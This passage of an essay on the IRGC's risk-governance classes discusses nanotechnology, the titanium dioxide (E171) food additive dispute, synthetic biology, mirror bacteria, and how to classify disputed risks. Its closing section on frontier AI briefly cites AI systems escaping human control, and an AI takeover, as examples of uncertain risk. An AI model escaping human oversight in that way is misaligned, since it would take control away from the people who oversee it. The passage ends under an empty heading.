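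Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Their complaint concerns rights as well as hazards, so evidence that category 1 plants are safe would answer only part of it. The Commission held a 12-week public consultation in 2022 and met governments and interest groups, but it left legislators to weigh those rights. After July 2028, shoppers who want to avoid category 1 plants will mostly have to buy organic food.

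## Nanotechnology and synthetic biology, 2006 to 2026

Europeans had been arguing about genetically modified crops for years before the IRGC called them ambiguous, so the label did not predict that dispute. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology are harder tests of the framework, because the IRGC and its advisers classified both fields before many of the expected products existed.

### Two frames for nanotechnology

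Nanotechnology means making materials and devices with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Familiar substances can behave differently at this scale, partly because small particles have more surface for their weight. A gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, has a surface area of about 1.5 square metres if its particles are spheres 1,000 nanometres wide, and about 15 square metres if they are 100 nanometres wide. A larger surface usually speeds up chemical reactions, both in factories and in the lungs.

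*Nanotechnology and the Need for Risk Governance* (Renn and Roco, 2006) applied the IRGC's framework to nanotechnology. Mihail Roco, of the US National Science Foundation, was a chief planner of the American government's nanotechnology programme. Renn and Roco expected four overlapping generations of products and added existing materials with a natural nanostructure as a starting point.

| Products | Expected from | Examples | Frame | Class | Strategy |
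|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural nanostructures** | Already in use | Materials whose chemistry alone determines their properties | 1 | Simple | Routine regulation |
| **Passive nanostructures** | 2000 | Coatings, particles in cosmetics or food | 1 | Complex | Expert analysis, safety margins |
| **Active nanostructures** | 2005 | Targeted drugs, sensors, nerve implants | 2 | Uncertain | Precaution, resilience |
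| **Systems of nanosystems** | 2010 | Artificial organs, nanoscale robots | 2 | Uncertain, or ambiguous if large | Precaution or discourse |
| **Molecular nanosystems** | 2015 to 2020 | Devices designed molecule by molecule | 2 | Ambiguous | Discourse |

A passive nanostructure, such as a particle in paint, stays much the same while in use. An active one changes, as when a drug carrier alters its shape and chemistry inside the body. Frame 1 covers passive nanostructures and whether they harm people or wildlife. Toxicologists can study that, and the main argument is about how much precaution to take in the meantime. Frame 2 covers active nanostructures, and its concerns include human identity, control of the brain and social change that comes faster than people can cope with. Renn and Roco thought conventional risk analysis would have no bearing on arguments about these concerns. They recommended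 research on public concerns, ethical debate and forums such as citizens' juries.

They wanted to keep the frames apart in research and public communication, so that a dispute about the future of humanity would not hold up basic safety tests and one accident with a powder would not discredit the whole field. IRGC's policy brief *Nanotechnology Risk Governance* therefore has a separate annex of recommendations for each frame.

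The separation makes sense for laboratory work, but it fits badly with Renn and Roco's account of ambiguity. They describe ambiguity as depending on how people respond to a hazard, and say it can be added to any of the other classes. Their example, a variant of Renn's nerve-cell example, is nanoparticles that enter brain tissue without causing observable harm. Such particles can be passive, which would put the example in Frame 1 and in the class they call complex. Officials following the table would then treat objections to eating the particles as questions for toxicologists.

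There was also little evidence that ambiguity would arise mainly with the later generations of nanotechnology. Renn and Roco report that the word "nanotechnology" meant little or nothing to more than 90% of people surveyed. The few surveys available rarely found fears of self-copying robots. People worried more that someone would use the technology to harm others or that it would worsen inequality, and passive materials, the first generation, could lead to both.

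### What regulators did

Renn and Roco expected formal regulations to take about ten years and urged companies to adopt voluntary codes in the meantime. They were roughly right about the delay. The EU has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials since 2013, but its chemicals law, REACH, has set specific information requirements for nanomaterials only since 2020.

In 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made or used. By that December, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials. The agency estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported.

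Organisers also tried public discussion. In March 2008, researchers brought together 74 people at six sites in the United States to consider using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, a typical Frame 2 subject. No pending agency decision depended on their answer. France planned 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters who believed the government had already committed to the technology shouted down several meetings, and the organisers closed others to the public or moved them online.

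The French meetings covered both frames at once, which Renn and Roco had advised against. But separate meetings would have done little to satisfy the protesters, because they objected that the debate came too late to change anything.

From late 2020, hundreds of millions of people received active nanostructures in Covid vaccines, which used fatty particles about 100 nanometres across to carry genetic instructions into cells. Medicines regulators judged these vaccines by clinical trials, as they would any other vaccine. People argued fiercely about side effects and compulsory vaccination, but much less about the use of nanotechnology. Renn and Roco had foreseen that the categories could change as knowledge and public opinion developed, but it would have been hard to predict from their scheme that the longest technical dispute would be about a passive material people had been eating for decades.

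### Titanium dioxide in food

Renn and Roco named titanium dioxide among the most common nanoparticles in industry and listed nanoparticles in food as potentially high-risk products because so many people would be exposed. Food-grade titanium dioxide (E171 in Europe) whitens sweets, icing and chewing gum. By number, up to half of its particles can be smaller than 100 nanometres. Titanium dioxide would count as a complex risk because it is a passive nanostructure, and would therefore be a matter for experts.

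In 2016, EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, found no cause for concern in the available data on the food additive E171 (titanium dioxide) but asked for better evidence on reproduction. The next year, researchers at INRA, a French public institute, reported on rats given 10 mg of E171 per kilogram of body weight a day in their drinking water. After 100 days, 4 of 11 rats had small colon lesions that can precede cancer. An industry-funded study then found no comparable effect in rats given much larger doses, up to 0.5% of their feed. France suspended the additive in food from January 2020.

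EFSA changed its conclusion in May 2021. A new reproduction study had found no harm to fertility or development even at the highest dose, 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, but EFSA was concerned about genotoxicity, or damage to genetic material. In some experiments, titanium dioxide particles had broken DNA strands or damaged chromosomes, although they had not caused gene mutations. EFSA could not identify a particle size above which the damage stopped, and it was unsure whether there was a harmless dose. It therefore declined to set a safe daily intake and concluded that E171 could no longer be considered safe as a food additive.

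Other bodies reviewed much the same studies and disagreed.

| Body | Main reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **EFSA, 2021** | Genotoxicity cannot be ruled out, and particles may accumulate in the body | No longer considered safe |
| **Health Canada, 2022** | Studies of food-grade material in the diet show no cancer or DNA damage | No conclusive evidence of a concern |
| **Joint WHO and UN food committee, 2023** | The gut absorbs very little, and no hazard is identifiable in the diet | No numerical limit needed |
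| **UK Committee on Toxicity, 2024** | The reproduction study supports a limit of 10 mg per kilogram a day | Risk to health unlikely |

The British limit is one hundredth of the highest dose in the reproduction study, following the traditional safety margin in food toxicology. EFSA had the same study but declined to apply the margin, because a hundredfold reduction does not ensure safety if even the smallest dose can damage DNA.

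EFSA and Health Canada disagreed partly about which experiments to count. E171, the food additive titanium dioxide, forms clumps in food, so some laboratories break up the clumps with ultrasound and give animals the particles in water, while others test purely nano-sized material. EFSA considered these experiments relevant because E171 contains some very small particles. Health Canada gave more weight to experiments in which animals ate the additive in their feed, as people do. In an American experiment published in 1979, rats and mice ate feed containing up to 5% titanium dioxide for about two years, and the investigators concluded that it did not cause cancer. EFSA responded that nobody had done a suitable cancer study of the nanoparticles.

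The joint committee and EFSA also emphasised different but compatible facts about absorption. Suppose someone eats 100 mg of E171 a day, absorbs a thousandth of it, and takes 300 days to eliminate half of what is absorbed. The daily uptake is only 0.1 mg, but the body will eventually hold about 43 mg. The joint committee could reasonably stress the small uptake and EFSA the accumulation, but neither figure is evidence of whether 43 mg does any damage.

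The standard of proof mattered at least as much. EU law permits a food additive only if the evidence shows that it poses no safety concern at the proposed level of use, so unresolved doubt was enough to remove E171. Health Canada emphasised that there was no conclusive evidence of harm. Two panels that agreed about the DNA experiments could reach opposite decisions under these standards.

The EU banned titanium dioxide (E171) in food in January 2022 and gave manufacturers until August to stop using it. It still allowed the additive in medicines, where replacing it could require companies to reformulate and retest thousands of products, and the European Commission confirmed that exception in 2025. The difference is easier to justify by the benefits than by the hazard, because a reliable supply of tablets is worth much more than whiter sweets. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration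 has allowed titanium dioxide at up to 1% of a food's weight, and in 2023 it began reviewing a petition to revoke that permission.

On 1 August 2025, the EU's highest court upheld a 2022 judgment that annulled the Commission's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. The Commission had based the classification partly on lung tumours in rats that had inhaled large amounts. The court upheld the annulment because the EU's scientific committee had not considered everything relevant to how far the particles had overloaded the rats' lungs. The ruling did not affect the ban on titanium dioxide in food.

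When the EU removed the food additive E171, it in effect treated an unresolved complex risk as an uncertain one, as Renn's white paper advises. The other bodies saw too little doubt to justify that step. The case also involved some interpretative ambiguity over whether broken DNA strands in an experiment indicate harm to people who eat the additive.

### Why the IRGC called synthetic biology uncertain

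The IRGC's advice on synthetic biology drew heavily on the European dispute over genetically modified crops. Its *Risk Governance of Synthetic Biology* (2009), a paper for an expert workshop, warned that decisions taken at the earliest stage of a technology can have perverse effects that are hard to undo. It also observed that scientists and companies make pressure groups look more credible when they try to minimise scrutiny. It called governance "appropriate" if it enabled innovation, minimised risks to people and the environment, and balanced the interests and values of those involved.

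The IRGC published its guidelines in 2010, after the workshop. Heather Lowrie and Joyce Tait of the University of Edinburgh wrote them. Their research centre had developed the idea of appropriate governance. The 2009 paper advised regulators to look first at the rules for the industry a new product would join, which for a synthetic vaccine would be the rules for vaccines. It recommended rules that distinguish between products on relevant grounds over rules that restrict them all.

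This advice works well for a familiar product made in a new way, but less well for an unfamiliar organism. American guidelines for genetic research, for example, set containment requirements according to how dangerous the parent organism was. But as the IRGC pointed out in its paper, synthetic techniques could produce mixtures with no obvious parent.

In 2017, the IRGC used synthetic biology as an example of uncertainty because nobody could be sure of the risks and benefits of future products or of how well future regulation would work. It used genetically modified crops as an example of ambiguity because industry and the public had already taken opposing positions. The two labels therefore describe different stages of a controversy at least as much as different kinds of knowledge.

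The IRGC had also anticipated disputes over values. Its 2009 paper listed patents on living things, global justice and the morality of creating new life among the main concerns, and more safety data would not settle any of them. The IRGC's web page *Synthetic biology* mentions "ambiguities and controversies" over modified organisms and over gene drives, which spread chosen genes through a wild population.

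HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that participants in public debates viewed synthetic biology more favourably than other genetic modification. HSE suggested that they could see general benefits and not only profits for companies. This gave some reason to expect a calmer debate, but it is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because people who approve of a vaccine made in a closed tank may still object to releasing an altered mosquito.

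The IRGC concluded from the uncertainty about synthetic organisms that regulators should balance benefits against threats. Opponents could accept that uncertainty and still reject the advice. Econexus' *A Submission to the Convention on Biological Diversity’s Subsidiary Body* (2011), which several campaign groups supported, argued that the behaviour of synthetic organisms was inherently uncertain and unpredictable. In 2012, more than 100 groups called for a moratorium on the organisms' release and commercial use.

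The argument continued in October 2025, when members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted a policy of judging synthetic biology case by case. They narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make short mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes can hardly break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of mirror-image molecules.

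In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, which they thought would take at least a decade to make. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages on the dangers. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

The immune system recognises many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules and cuts up bacterial proteins as part of its response. The scientists argued that both steps might fail against mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail too. A mirror bacterium could feed on substances that have no left- or right-handed form, such as glycerol, so it might grow in soil, plants, animals and people. The scientists recommended that nobody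 create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They did not want to stop research on mirror-image drugs.

The small, reversible steps that the IRGC recommends for uncertain risks offer little protection against mirror bacteria, because the bacteria would multiply. If they doubled once a week and food did not run out, a single escaped cell would have 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, descendants after a year. Releasing a thousandth as much of a chemical leaves a thousandth as much in the environment, but reducing an escape of mirror bacteria from 1,000 cells to one would only delay their growth by ten weeks.

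Sceptics replied that mirror bacteria might well run out of food, because they could not digest most of the sugars and proteins around them and would have to compete with ordinary bacteria for the rest. This is a good reason to lower the estimated probability of disaster, though it may not apply if someone engineers the bacteria to use common sugars. Researchers can test parts of the argument without making a mirror cell, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules.

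Another objection concerned which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remained a remote prospect and that broad limits would hold back useful work on molecules. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could produce long mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. A ban on mirror organisms alone does not settle whether scientists should be allowed to build mirror ribosomes.

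Several bodies supported the warning, though none of their statements legally binds a laboratory. In February 2025, many participants in a meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975, signed a statement against creating mirror life. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Human-capital architecture for biosafety and responsible synthetic biology* turns the committee's principles into practical questions, such as whether anyone could monitor or reverse a release and whether local people could refuse it. For a mirror bacterium that spread on its own, the answers would probably all be no. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life among its reasons for moving the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, and noted that countries had no agreed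 plan to deal with it.

### How well the classes predicted the disputes

Experts disagreed about titanium dioxide, even though it was in the class where they were most likely to agree and they had decades of animal studies to work with. By contrast, many leading researchers quickly supported the same precaution against mirror bacteria, which did not exist, and the case against them depended largely on inference.

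The interests of those involved explain this better than the state of knowledge does. Manufacturers used E171 in thousands of products, and regulators had legal duties to meet and past approvals to defend. Hardly anyone stood to lose income if nobody built a mirror bacterium. The mirror ribosome, which could have commercial value, has predictably caused more disagreement among the researchers.

The risk classes also had little visible influence on decisions. EU food law would have required the removal of E171 regardless of its risk class. The scientists who warned about mirror life based their precautionary conclusion on the biology. *OECD Publishes Policy Paper on Anticipatory Governance for Responsible Innovation* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that the OECD used its own framework for emerging technologies when it reviewed its members' policies on synthetic biology in May 2026.

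The IRGC's rule for participation could have made more difference. Once officials treated E171 as uncertain, the rule would have brought sweet makers and people who take tablets into the discussion. Mirror life could affect everyone, but the discussion has mostly been among researchers, funders and biosecurity specialists.

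## Assigning a class while the dispute is still open, 1999 to 2026

Officials would have had to settle E171's class before they could apply the IRGC's rule for participation, and the expert bodies disagreed about how much doubt remained. The same difficulty arises whenever people dispute a risk's class, because officials use the class to decide who should take part, and the people who take part influence the class.

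### The circle between class and participants

Suppose an agency uses only two of the IRGC's classes. Experts discuss complex risks alone, and the public joins them for ambiguous ones. Let P(c) be the group that takes part when the class is c, and let C(P) be the class that group P would choose. A class is stable if the group that goes with it would choose the same class again:

C(P(c)) = c

| Experts alone would choose | Experts and public together would choose | Stable classes |
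|---|---|---|
| Complex | Complex | Complex |
| Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Complex | Ambiguous | Both |
| Ambiguous | Complex | Neither |

If both classes are stable, the result depends on whom the agency asks first. Experts who meet alone will call the risk complex, while a mixed group will call it ambiguous, and either classification keeps the same people in the discussion. It is probably rarer for neither class to be stable. In that case, the experts say the question is about values and refer it to the public, who say they only want to know whether the thing is harmful and refer it back to the experts.

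An agency can break the circle by having one fixed group classify every risk. But someone has to choose that group, and anyone who dislikes its likely answer can dispute the choice. Appointing another group to settle that dispute raises the same question, and this could continue indefinitely. In practice, every agency stops somewhere, and the important question is how the stopping point affects the result.

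### Cassandra or Medusa

In a hypothetical case, a water company plans to lay cheap plastic pipes to the homes of 5 million people. The pipes release small amounts of a chemical softener. Kidney specialists think it will give 2% of users, or 100,000 people, a serious kidney disease about 30 years later. Toxicologists put the chance at one in a million, or five cases, and consider the public's fear of the pipes groundless. Some residents are protesting, but the government sees no reason to intervene.

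Under the WBGU's rules, the kidney specialists would classify the pipes as a Cassandra risk (probable, serious harm after a long delay) and the toxicologists as a Medusa risk (a slight risk that frightens people). The remedies Klinke and Renn list for the two types conflict. Experts on frontier AI are split between the same two types in much the same way.

| | Kidney specialists: Cassandra | Toxicologists: Medusa |
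|---|---|---|
| **Message to the public** | Take a distant danger seriously | The danger is small |
| **The softener** | Find a substitute and limit its use | No restriction once research confirms that it is harmless |
| **Institutions** | Long-term commitments by companies and governments | Independent bodies that people trust |
| **Future damage** | Set up a fund and prepare for it | No preparation |

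The conflict over restrictions is milder until that research is done. Both types also call for public participation. For a Cassandra risk, it is meant to make the people affected more aware of the risk, while for a Medusa risk it is meant to help worried people see the risk as normal. Anyone running meetings about the pipes would need to know which camp was right before choosing between these aims.

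An official who took both camps seriously could not choose either type, since Klinke and Renn reserve both for risks without scientific uncertainty. The official would probably choose Cyclops, because the worst case is roughly known but its probability is not, and would start with research into the probability. For this softener, a study of people who drink the water might take 30 years to produce a result.

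### Delphi rounds and pedigree scores

Klinke and Renn thought specialists could classify a risk "almost automatically" if nobody disputed the data. They suggested Delphi rounds or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, when experts disagreed. They expected these methods to remove superficial disagreements and produce defensible arguments for the positions that remained.

This would work well if the toxicologists had not seen the kidney specialists' latest data. If both camps keep their estimates, the combined figure depends on how the organisers combine them. The ordinary average of 2% and one in a million is about 1%, or 50,000 cases. The geometric mean, which analysts often prefer for estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 7,000, or 700 cases. Organisers who report the median of an 11-member panel will get five cases if six members are toxicologists,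 and 100,000 if six are kidney specialists. A meta-analysis has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which studies to include, as the dispute over glyphosate showed.

For disputes that remained, Klinke and Renn recommended the "pedigree" scheme that Funtowicz and Ravetz published in 1990. It rates how a number was produced, on a scale from 0 to 4. One score covers the quality of the data, from guesses up to experiments, and another covers how far colleagues agree. Suppose the kidney specialists extrapolated from rats given large doses, while the toxicologists relied on a study that followed factory workers for only ten years. Both estimates might get middling scores, and an official would learn that neither was good enough to settle which class the risk belonged in.

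The scheme is less useful for deciding whether a dissenting camp deserves a hearing. Its agreement scale gives a finding the top score if only cranks reject it and a middle score if there are competing schools, so whoever fills in the form has to decide whether the kidney specialists are cranks or a competing school.

### Leaving the decision to politicians

Klinke and Renn did not expect these methods to settle every case. They wrote that classification "is not a scientific task", although for practical reasons they wanted scientific advisers or agency specialists to do it. If the rating stayed controversial, a political body should weigh the evidence and the arguments. If the public also questioned the science and protested, scientists, politicians and citizens should classify the risk together. For the European Union, they suggested building on the committees through which member states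 supervise the Commission.

A political body has the advantage of being accountable to voters, at least in a democracy. But Klinke and Renn themselves blamed short election periods for the neglect of Cassandra risks. A minister who faces an election in two years would have to defend the cost of better pipes now and would get no credit for illnesses avoided in 30 years, so the minister has a reason to side with the toxicologists regardless of the evidence.

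The rule for bringing in citizens has a similar bias, because it takes effect only when people are already alarmed. It would work for the pipes because some residents are protesting. But if the kidney specialists were right and nobody had noticed, the politicians would classify the risk without the public, even though the Cassandra type was meant to address public indifference to a distant harm.

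### The screening board

In the IRGC's 2005 white paper, Renn asked who decides whether a risk is simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous. He thought it best to involve stakeholders in the decision, and proposed a screening board made up of members of the teams that assess the risk and people's concerns, risk managers, and key stakeholders such as industry, campaign groups and other agencies. He called their discussion a "design discourse". Besides choosing the class, the board would set priorities, select assessment methods and organise participation in the later stages.

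The board avoids the circularity because the same kinds of people sit on it whatever class they choose. However, Renn doesn't specify how many seats each group gets or what voting rule the board uses. If five members of a nine-member board called the pipes complex and four called them ambiguous, giving one of the company's seats to a residents' association could reverse the result. The wider public has no seats, although the board's decision determines whether the public may take part later.

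Renn wanted the board to classify each risk before the assessment began, but by his own definitions, ambiguity and uncertainty usually become clear only after the assessment. The board's choice is therefore only a forecast, and Renn accepted that the class might change as new data came in.

A later review helps only if someone collects information that could change the class. If the board calls the pipes complex and the agency consults only experts, it may learn a lot about kidneys without finding out whether residents object to having no choice of water supply. Dreyer and colleagues proposed in 2007 that agencies use concern assessment to study how ambiguous every risk could become. This is a good safeguard because the evidence of ambiguity would not depend on who sat on the board.

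Board members also know which procedure each class leads to. The company gains if the board calls the pipes complex, because the residents will then have little part in the discussion, and the residents gain if it calls them ambiguous. Each side can vote for the procedure it wants and present the vote as a judgement about the state of knowledge. Stirling argued in 2008 that powerful groups can use public participation, as well as expert analysis, to justify what they already favour. He wanted participation and analysis to open up the range of options instead of closing the debate around one.

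Some people can also benefit from keeping a debate open. Renn warned that some participants may gain if an inclusive process collapses, and he wanted organisers to watch for this. If the company had to wait for a class to be assigned, opponents who only needed to stop the pipes could do so by continuing to dispute the class.

If the board could not agree, Renn thought the only achievable compromise might be to analyse the worst case and work out how to monitor for it. The parties would look at how soon anyone could detect harm and whether they could still remove its source by then. This approach suits a phone mast, which a company can switch off in a minute. With the pipes, 5 million people would drink the water for 30 years before the first cases appeared, so monitoring would be worthwhile only if doctors could find an earlier sign of damage, such as protein in the urine.

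### A provisional class

An agency could instead give a disputed risk a provisional class and follow the more cautious procedure until someone justified a change. The Dutch government's Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) came close to this in *Uncertain Safety* (2009). It adopted the IRGC's four classes but wanted governments to look for uncertainty first and to treat ordinary risk calculation as a special case for problems with little uncertainty. For similar reasons, Hoppe advises treating every policy problem as unstructured at first.

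The argument for such a default is the usual one for precaution, that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that pipes without the softener cost an extra €500 million and that each case of kidney disease costs €50,000. If the kidney specialists are right, the cheap pipes will cause €5 billion of damage. With q as the probability that they are right, the better pipes are worth buying if

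q × €5 billion > €500 million

or if q is above 10%. The agency then doesn't have to decide which camp is right, only whether the kidney specialists have at least a one in ten chance of being right.

The threshold depends on values as well as costs. If the agency discounts future damage by 3% a year, €5 billion in 30 years counts as about €2.1 billion today, and the threshold rises to 24%. An agency that thinks q is about 15% would buy the better pipes if it didn't discount and the cheap ones if it did. People who agree about the effects on kidneys can still disagree about whether to discount.

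A cautious default is also different from an inclusive one. The agency could require the better pipes while consulting only experts, or it could consult the whole country and find that most people preferred lower water bills. An agency unsure of the class has to choose between the two defaults. Caution protects people better if the harm is irreversible, while inclusion does more for people whose objections nobody has heard.

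Any default class for disputed risks gives people a reason to start a dispute. Van Dijk and colleagues studied advice on electromagnetic fields, the WBGU's example of a Medusa risk. Van Asselt and van Bree report in *Uncertainty, precaution and risk governance* (2011) that van Dijk's team considered the health risk uncertain because at least some relevant scientists and stakeholders thought it was. Under this rule, experts cannot dismiss a minority by classifying its fears as exaggerated. But someone still has to decide who is relevant, and a broad definition would let any determined group move a risk into a more demanding class.

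That matters because extra caution can do harm. At the water company, the substitute for the softener might be worse for the kidneys. Löfstedt and colleagues described three cases in which exaggerated alarm about uncertain risks affected patients' safety, restricted markets unnecessarily or led people to adopt more dangerous substitutes. They supported newer approaches to risk, but wanted regulators to use public deliberation more selectively and to have other scientists review risk assessments.

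A provisional class therefore needs a way to end. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution, which the WRR quotes, says that measures should be open to review in light of new data and should make it possible to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The agency could require the water company to pay for an independent kidney study, and could set a date for reviewing the result. Without such a date, a provisional class might last as long as the EU's freeze on modified crops.

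Van Dijk and colleagues also suggested that scientific advisers could avoid choosing a class by setting out the competing interpretations, exploring what would follow from each, and outlining several courses of action. Politicians would then decide how cautious to be. For the pipes, the advisers could report the thresholds of 10% and 24% with the reasons for each camp's estimate. Like Stirling's plural and conditional advice, this keeps the disagreement visible, but it gives an agency no guidance on whom to invite to the discussion.

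### Dutch criticism of the classes

The WRR found the four classes useful but warned that every classification "comes with a time index". Asbestos was at first an uncertain risk, then a complex one, and is now simple enough for clear-cut rules. Officials initially treated nuclear energy as simple or complex, but it moved in the opposite direction once long-term waste and the spread of nuclear weapons entered the discussion. The WRR noted that a risk can change class because a new party joins the debate, so class and participants can affect each other in real disputes too.

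The WRR also criticised the IRGC for leaving uncertain risks exclusively to experts. This is unfair, because in the white paper Renn includes industry and affected groups in the discussion of how much uncertainty to accept. The criticism fits the earlier step better, where experts decide how much uncertainty there is.

The WRR, in a section on the limits of a "social engineering perspective", rejected the belief that governments could secure safety by analysing risks and issuing instructions. It was criticising the older approach to risk, not the IRGC's classes, but an official who looked up a class and mechanically applied the matching procedure would make much the same mistake.

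The WRR wanted public participation to identify gaps in knowledge and questions of value, without necessarily aiming at consensus. It suggested that parliament could do more of this through inquiries. A parliamentary inquiry into the pipes could question both camps in public before anyone assigned the risk to a class. Inquiries would be too slow and expensive for most risks, so someone would still have to select the few that deserved one.

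De Vries and colleagues went further in 2011 and rejected using such classes to guide risk management. According to van Asselt and van Bree, De Vries's team argued that a risk's class varies with time and place and may differ between groups. The team preferred to start from uncertainty and organise the work needed to turn it into a risk that people can assess. This avoids giving the pipes a misleading label, but the agency would still have to decide who does that work.

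### Whether agencies classify risks this way

The classes reached Dutch policy. In 2003, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency recommended different strategies for different types of risk problem, and the WRR saw the agency's influence in later cabinet papers on risk and on nanotechnology. Guidance from the environment ministry in 2004 called for involving the public earlier, with the level and form of involvement depending on the type of concern. However, the assessment agency had said that no blueprint existed for dealing with new and uncertain risks.

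There is less evidence that officials use the classes when they handle a particular risk. In *Risk governance*, van Asselt and Renn reviewed the research and concluded that institutions consistently treat complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks as if they were simple. Researchers may be more likely to study cases that went wrong, so this could be less common than it appears in the literature. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, the usual problem is that nobody considers the class, and a screening board would help simply by making officials discuss it.

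In *The practice of risk governance*, Boholm, Corvellec and Karlsson (2012) contrasted their approach with formal models such as the IRGC's. They studied public transport, river management and railway planning, and found that people dealt with risks through routines, trust, mutual understanding and a shared commitment to the infrastructure. Their findings give good reason to doubt that a general scheme can replace local experience, but are less helpful for the dispute over the pipes, where the two camps have no shared routine and may not trust each other.

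Officials may also be reluctant to announce that a risk is uncertain. Boholm interviewed staff at six Swedish government agencies for *Svenska myndigheters kommunikation om risk* and found little agreement on whether or how to communicate uncertainty. The staff thought it crucial to pass reliable expert knowledge to the public. An agency with that view would find it easier to call the pipes complex and wait for the experts than to admit that the experts might not find an answer.

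Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019), a review for regulators, recommends using the IRGC framework as a blueprint or a checklist, but notes that the framework does not explain how to carry out the work. Used as a checklist, the framework could remind an agency to ask about values as well as effects on the kidneys. The circularity matters less in that case, because the agency can ask about all four classes without using the answers to exclude anyone.

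### How the framework's designers responded

Renn and Klinke took up some of the criticism. In 2011, they and van Asselt, who had earlier called the scheme too rigid, suggested changes to it in the article *Coping with Complexity, Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Risk Governance*. Van Asselt and Renn also proposed three principles for risks that are not simple: communication and inclusion, integration, and reflection. They intended all three to apply throughout the process rather than as separate steps.

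If inclusion were a constant principle, assigning the wrong class at first would do less damage, because the residents would already be taking part when the experts discussed the softener. But agencies would lose some of the guidance the classes were meant to give. The escalator was useful because it showed when an agency could reasonably leave the public out, and most agencies lack the resources to include everyone every time.

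Klinke and Renn (2021), in *The Coming of Age of Risk Governance*, describe how their approach became more adaptive and then "postnormal", a term Funtowicz and Ravetz had used. The approach centres on deliberation that combines expertise, experience and tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people cannot easily write down. They also propose differentiated responsibility. A mixed group could discuss the class of risk and the evidence together, so kidney specialists, toxicologists, plumbers and residents would not have to wait for the risk to be classified before they met. Someone would still need to choose the members, and the group would need a way to decide if they disagreed.

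Some problems may be too complex for even a well-chosen group to classify. For *Systemic and Complex Risk Governance for Europe's Preparedness and Sustainability*, Durrant, Bognar and colleagues (2026) worked with experts on linked environmental risks to energy, finance, food and nature. They found a "complexity ceiling" beyond which experts and institutions struggled to keep an overview, so they recommended tools that let people work on the connections at a manageable scale. A screening board that had to put drought, crop failure and power cuts into one class could misjudge them even if all its members were impartial.

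## Where frontier AI risk falls in the scheme, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI arguably fits three of the IRGC's four risk classes. Laboratory experiments can partly answer whether a chatbot helps a beginner grow a dangerous virus, which suggests a complex risk. There is no accident record from which to calculate the chance that AI systems will escape human control, so that risk looks uncertain. People may agree on how much wealth and influence AI companies have gained but disagree about whether it is too much, which suggests an ambiguous risk. Putting all of frontier AI in one class would therefore mean using the wrong procedure for some of these risks.

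### Earlier attempts to classify AI

The IRGC closed in 2023, when the dispute over frontier AI was still growing. Morgan and colleagues' list of IRGC publications includes work on autonomous cars, decision-making algorithms and deepfakes, but nothing on frontier AI.

The IRGC's *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018) covers biased decisions, invasions of privacy, malicious use and the loss of human oversight. Some of these risks can be calculated as error rates, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate for an AI takeover. In one example, a system for identifying terrorist couriers from phone data had a false-alarm rate of only 0.008%, which still meant about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million people.

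In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) drew partly on the IRGC's work. He found that about a third of 35 leading sets of AI principles called for risk management, mostly without explaining how to measure risk. He wanted regulators to judge AI risks through discussion among the people involved, because he thought the greatest risks concerned matters such as fairness and justice, which are hard to turn into code. This is a good argument about automated criminal sentencing, one of his examples, but it is less persuasive for, say, a man-made epidemic, which almost everyone would call a disaster.

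Later writers have disagreed about what kind of problem AI is. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, applies Funtowicz and Ravetz's account of disputes in which both facts and values are open. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) explicitly identifies the central problem as complexity rather than ethical disagreement or a shortage of data. The IRGC uses "complexity" differently, because it expects expert work to deal with most complex risks. The 2025 paper treats the remaining uncertainty as irreducible, so the IRGC would call the risk uncertain.

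Writers who agree that AI is uncertain recommend different remedies. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, and prefers rules for specific uses. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early and on a large scale. The IRGC's precaution is closer to the second position, but Howell can consistently call AI uncertain without accepting it.

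None of these works assigns an official IRGC class to each danger, so any classification is an interpretation of the framework's rules and does not have the IRGC's authority.

### The range of expert estimates

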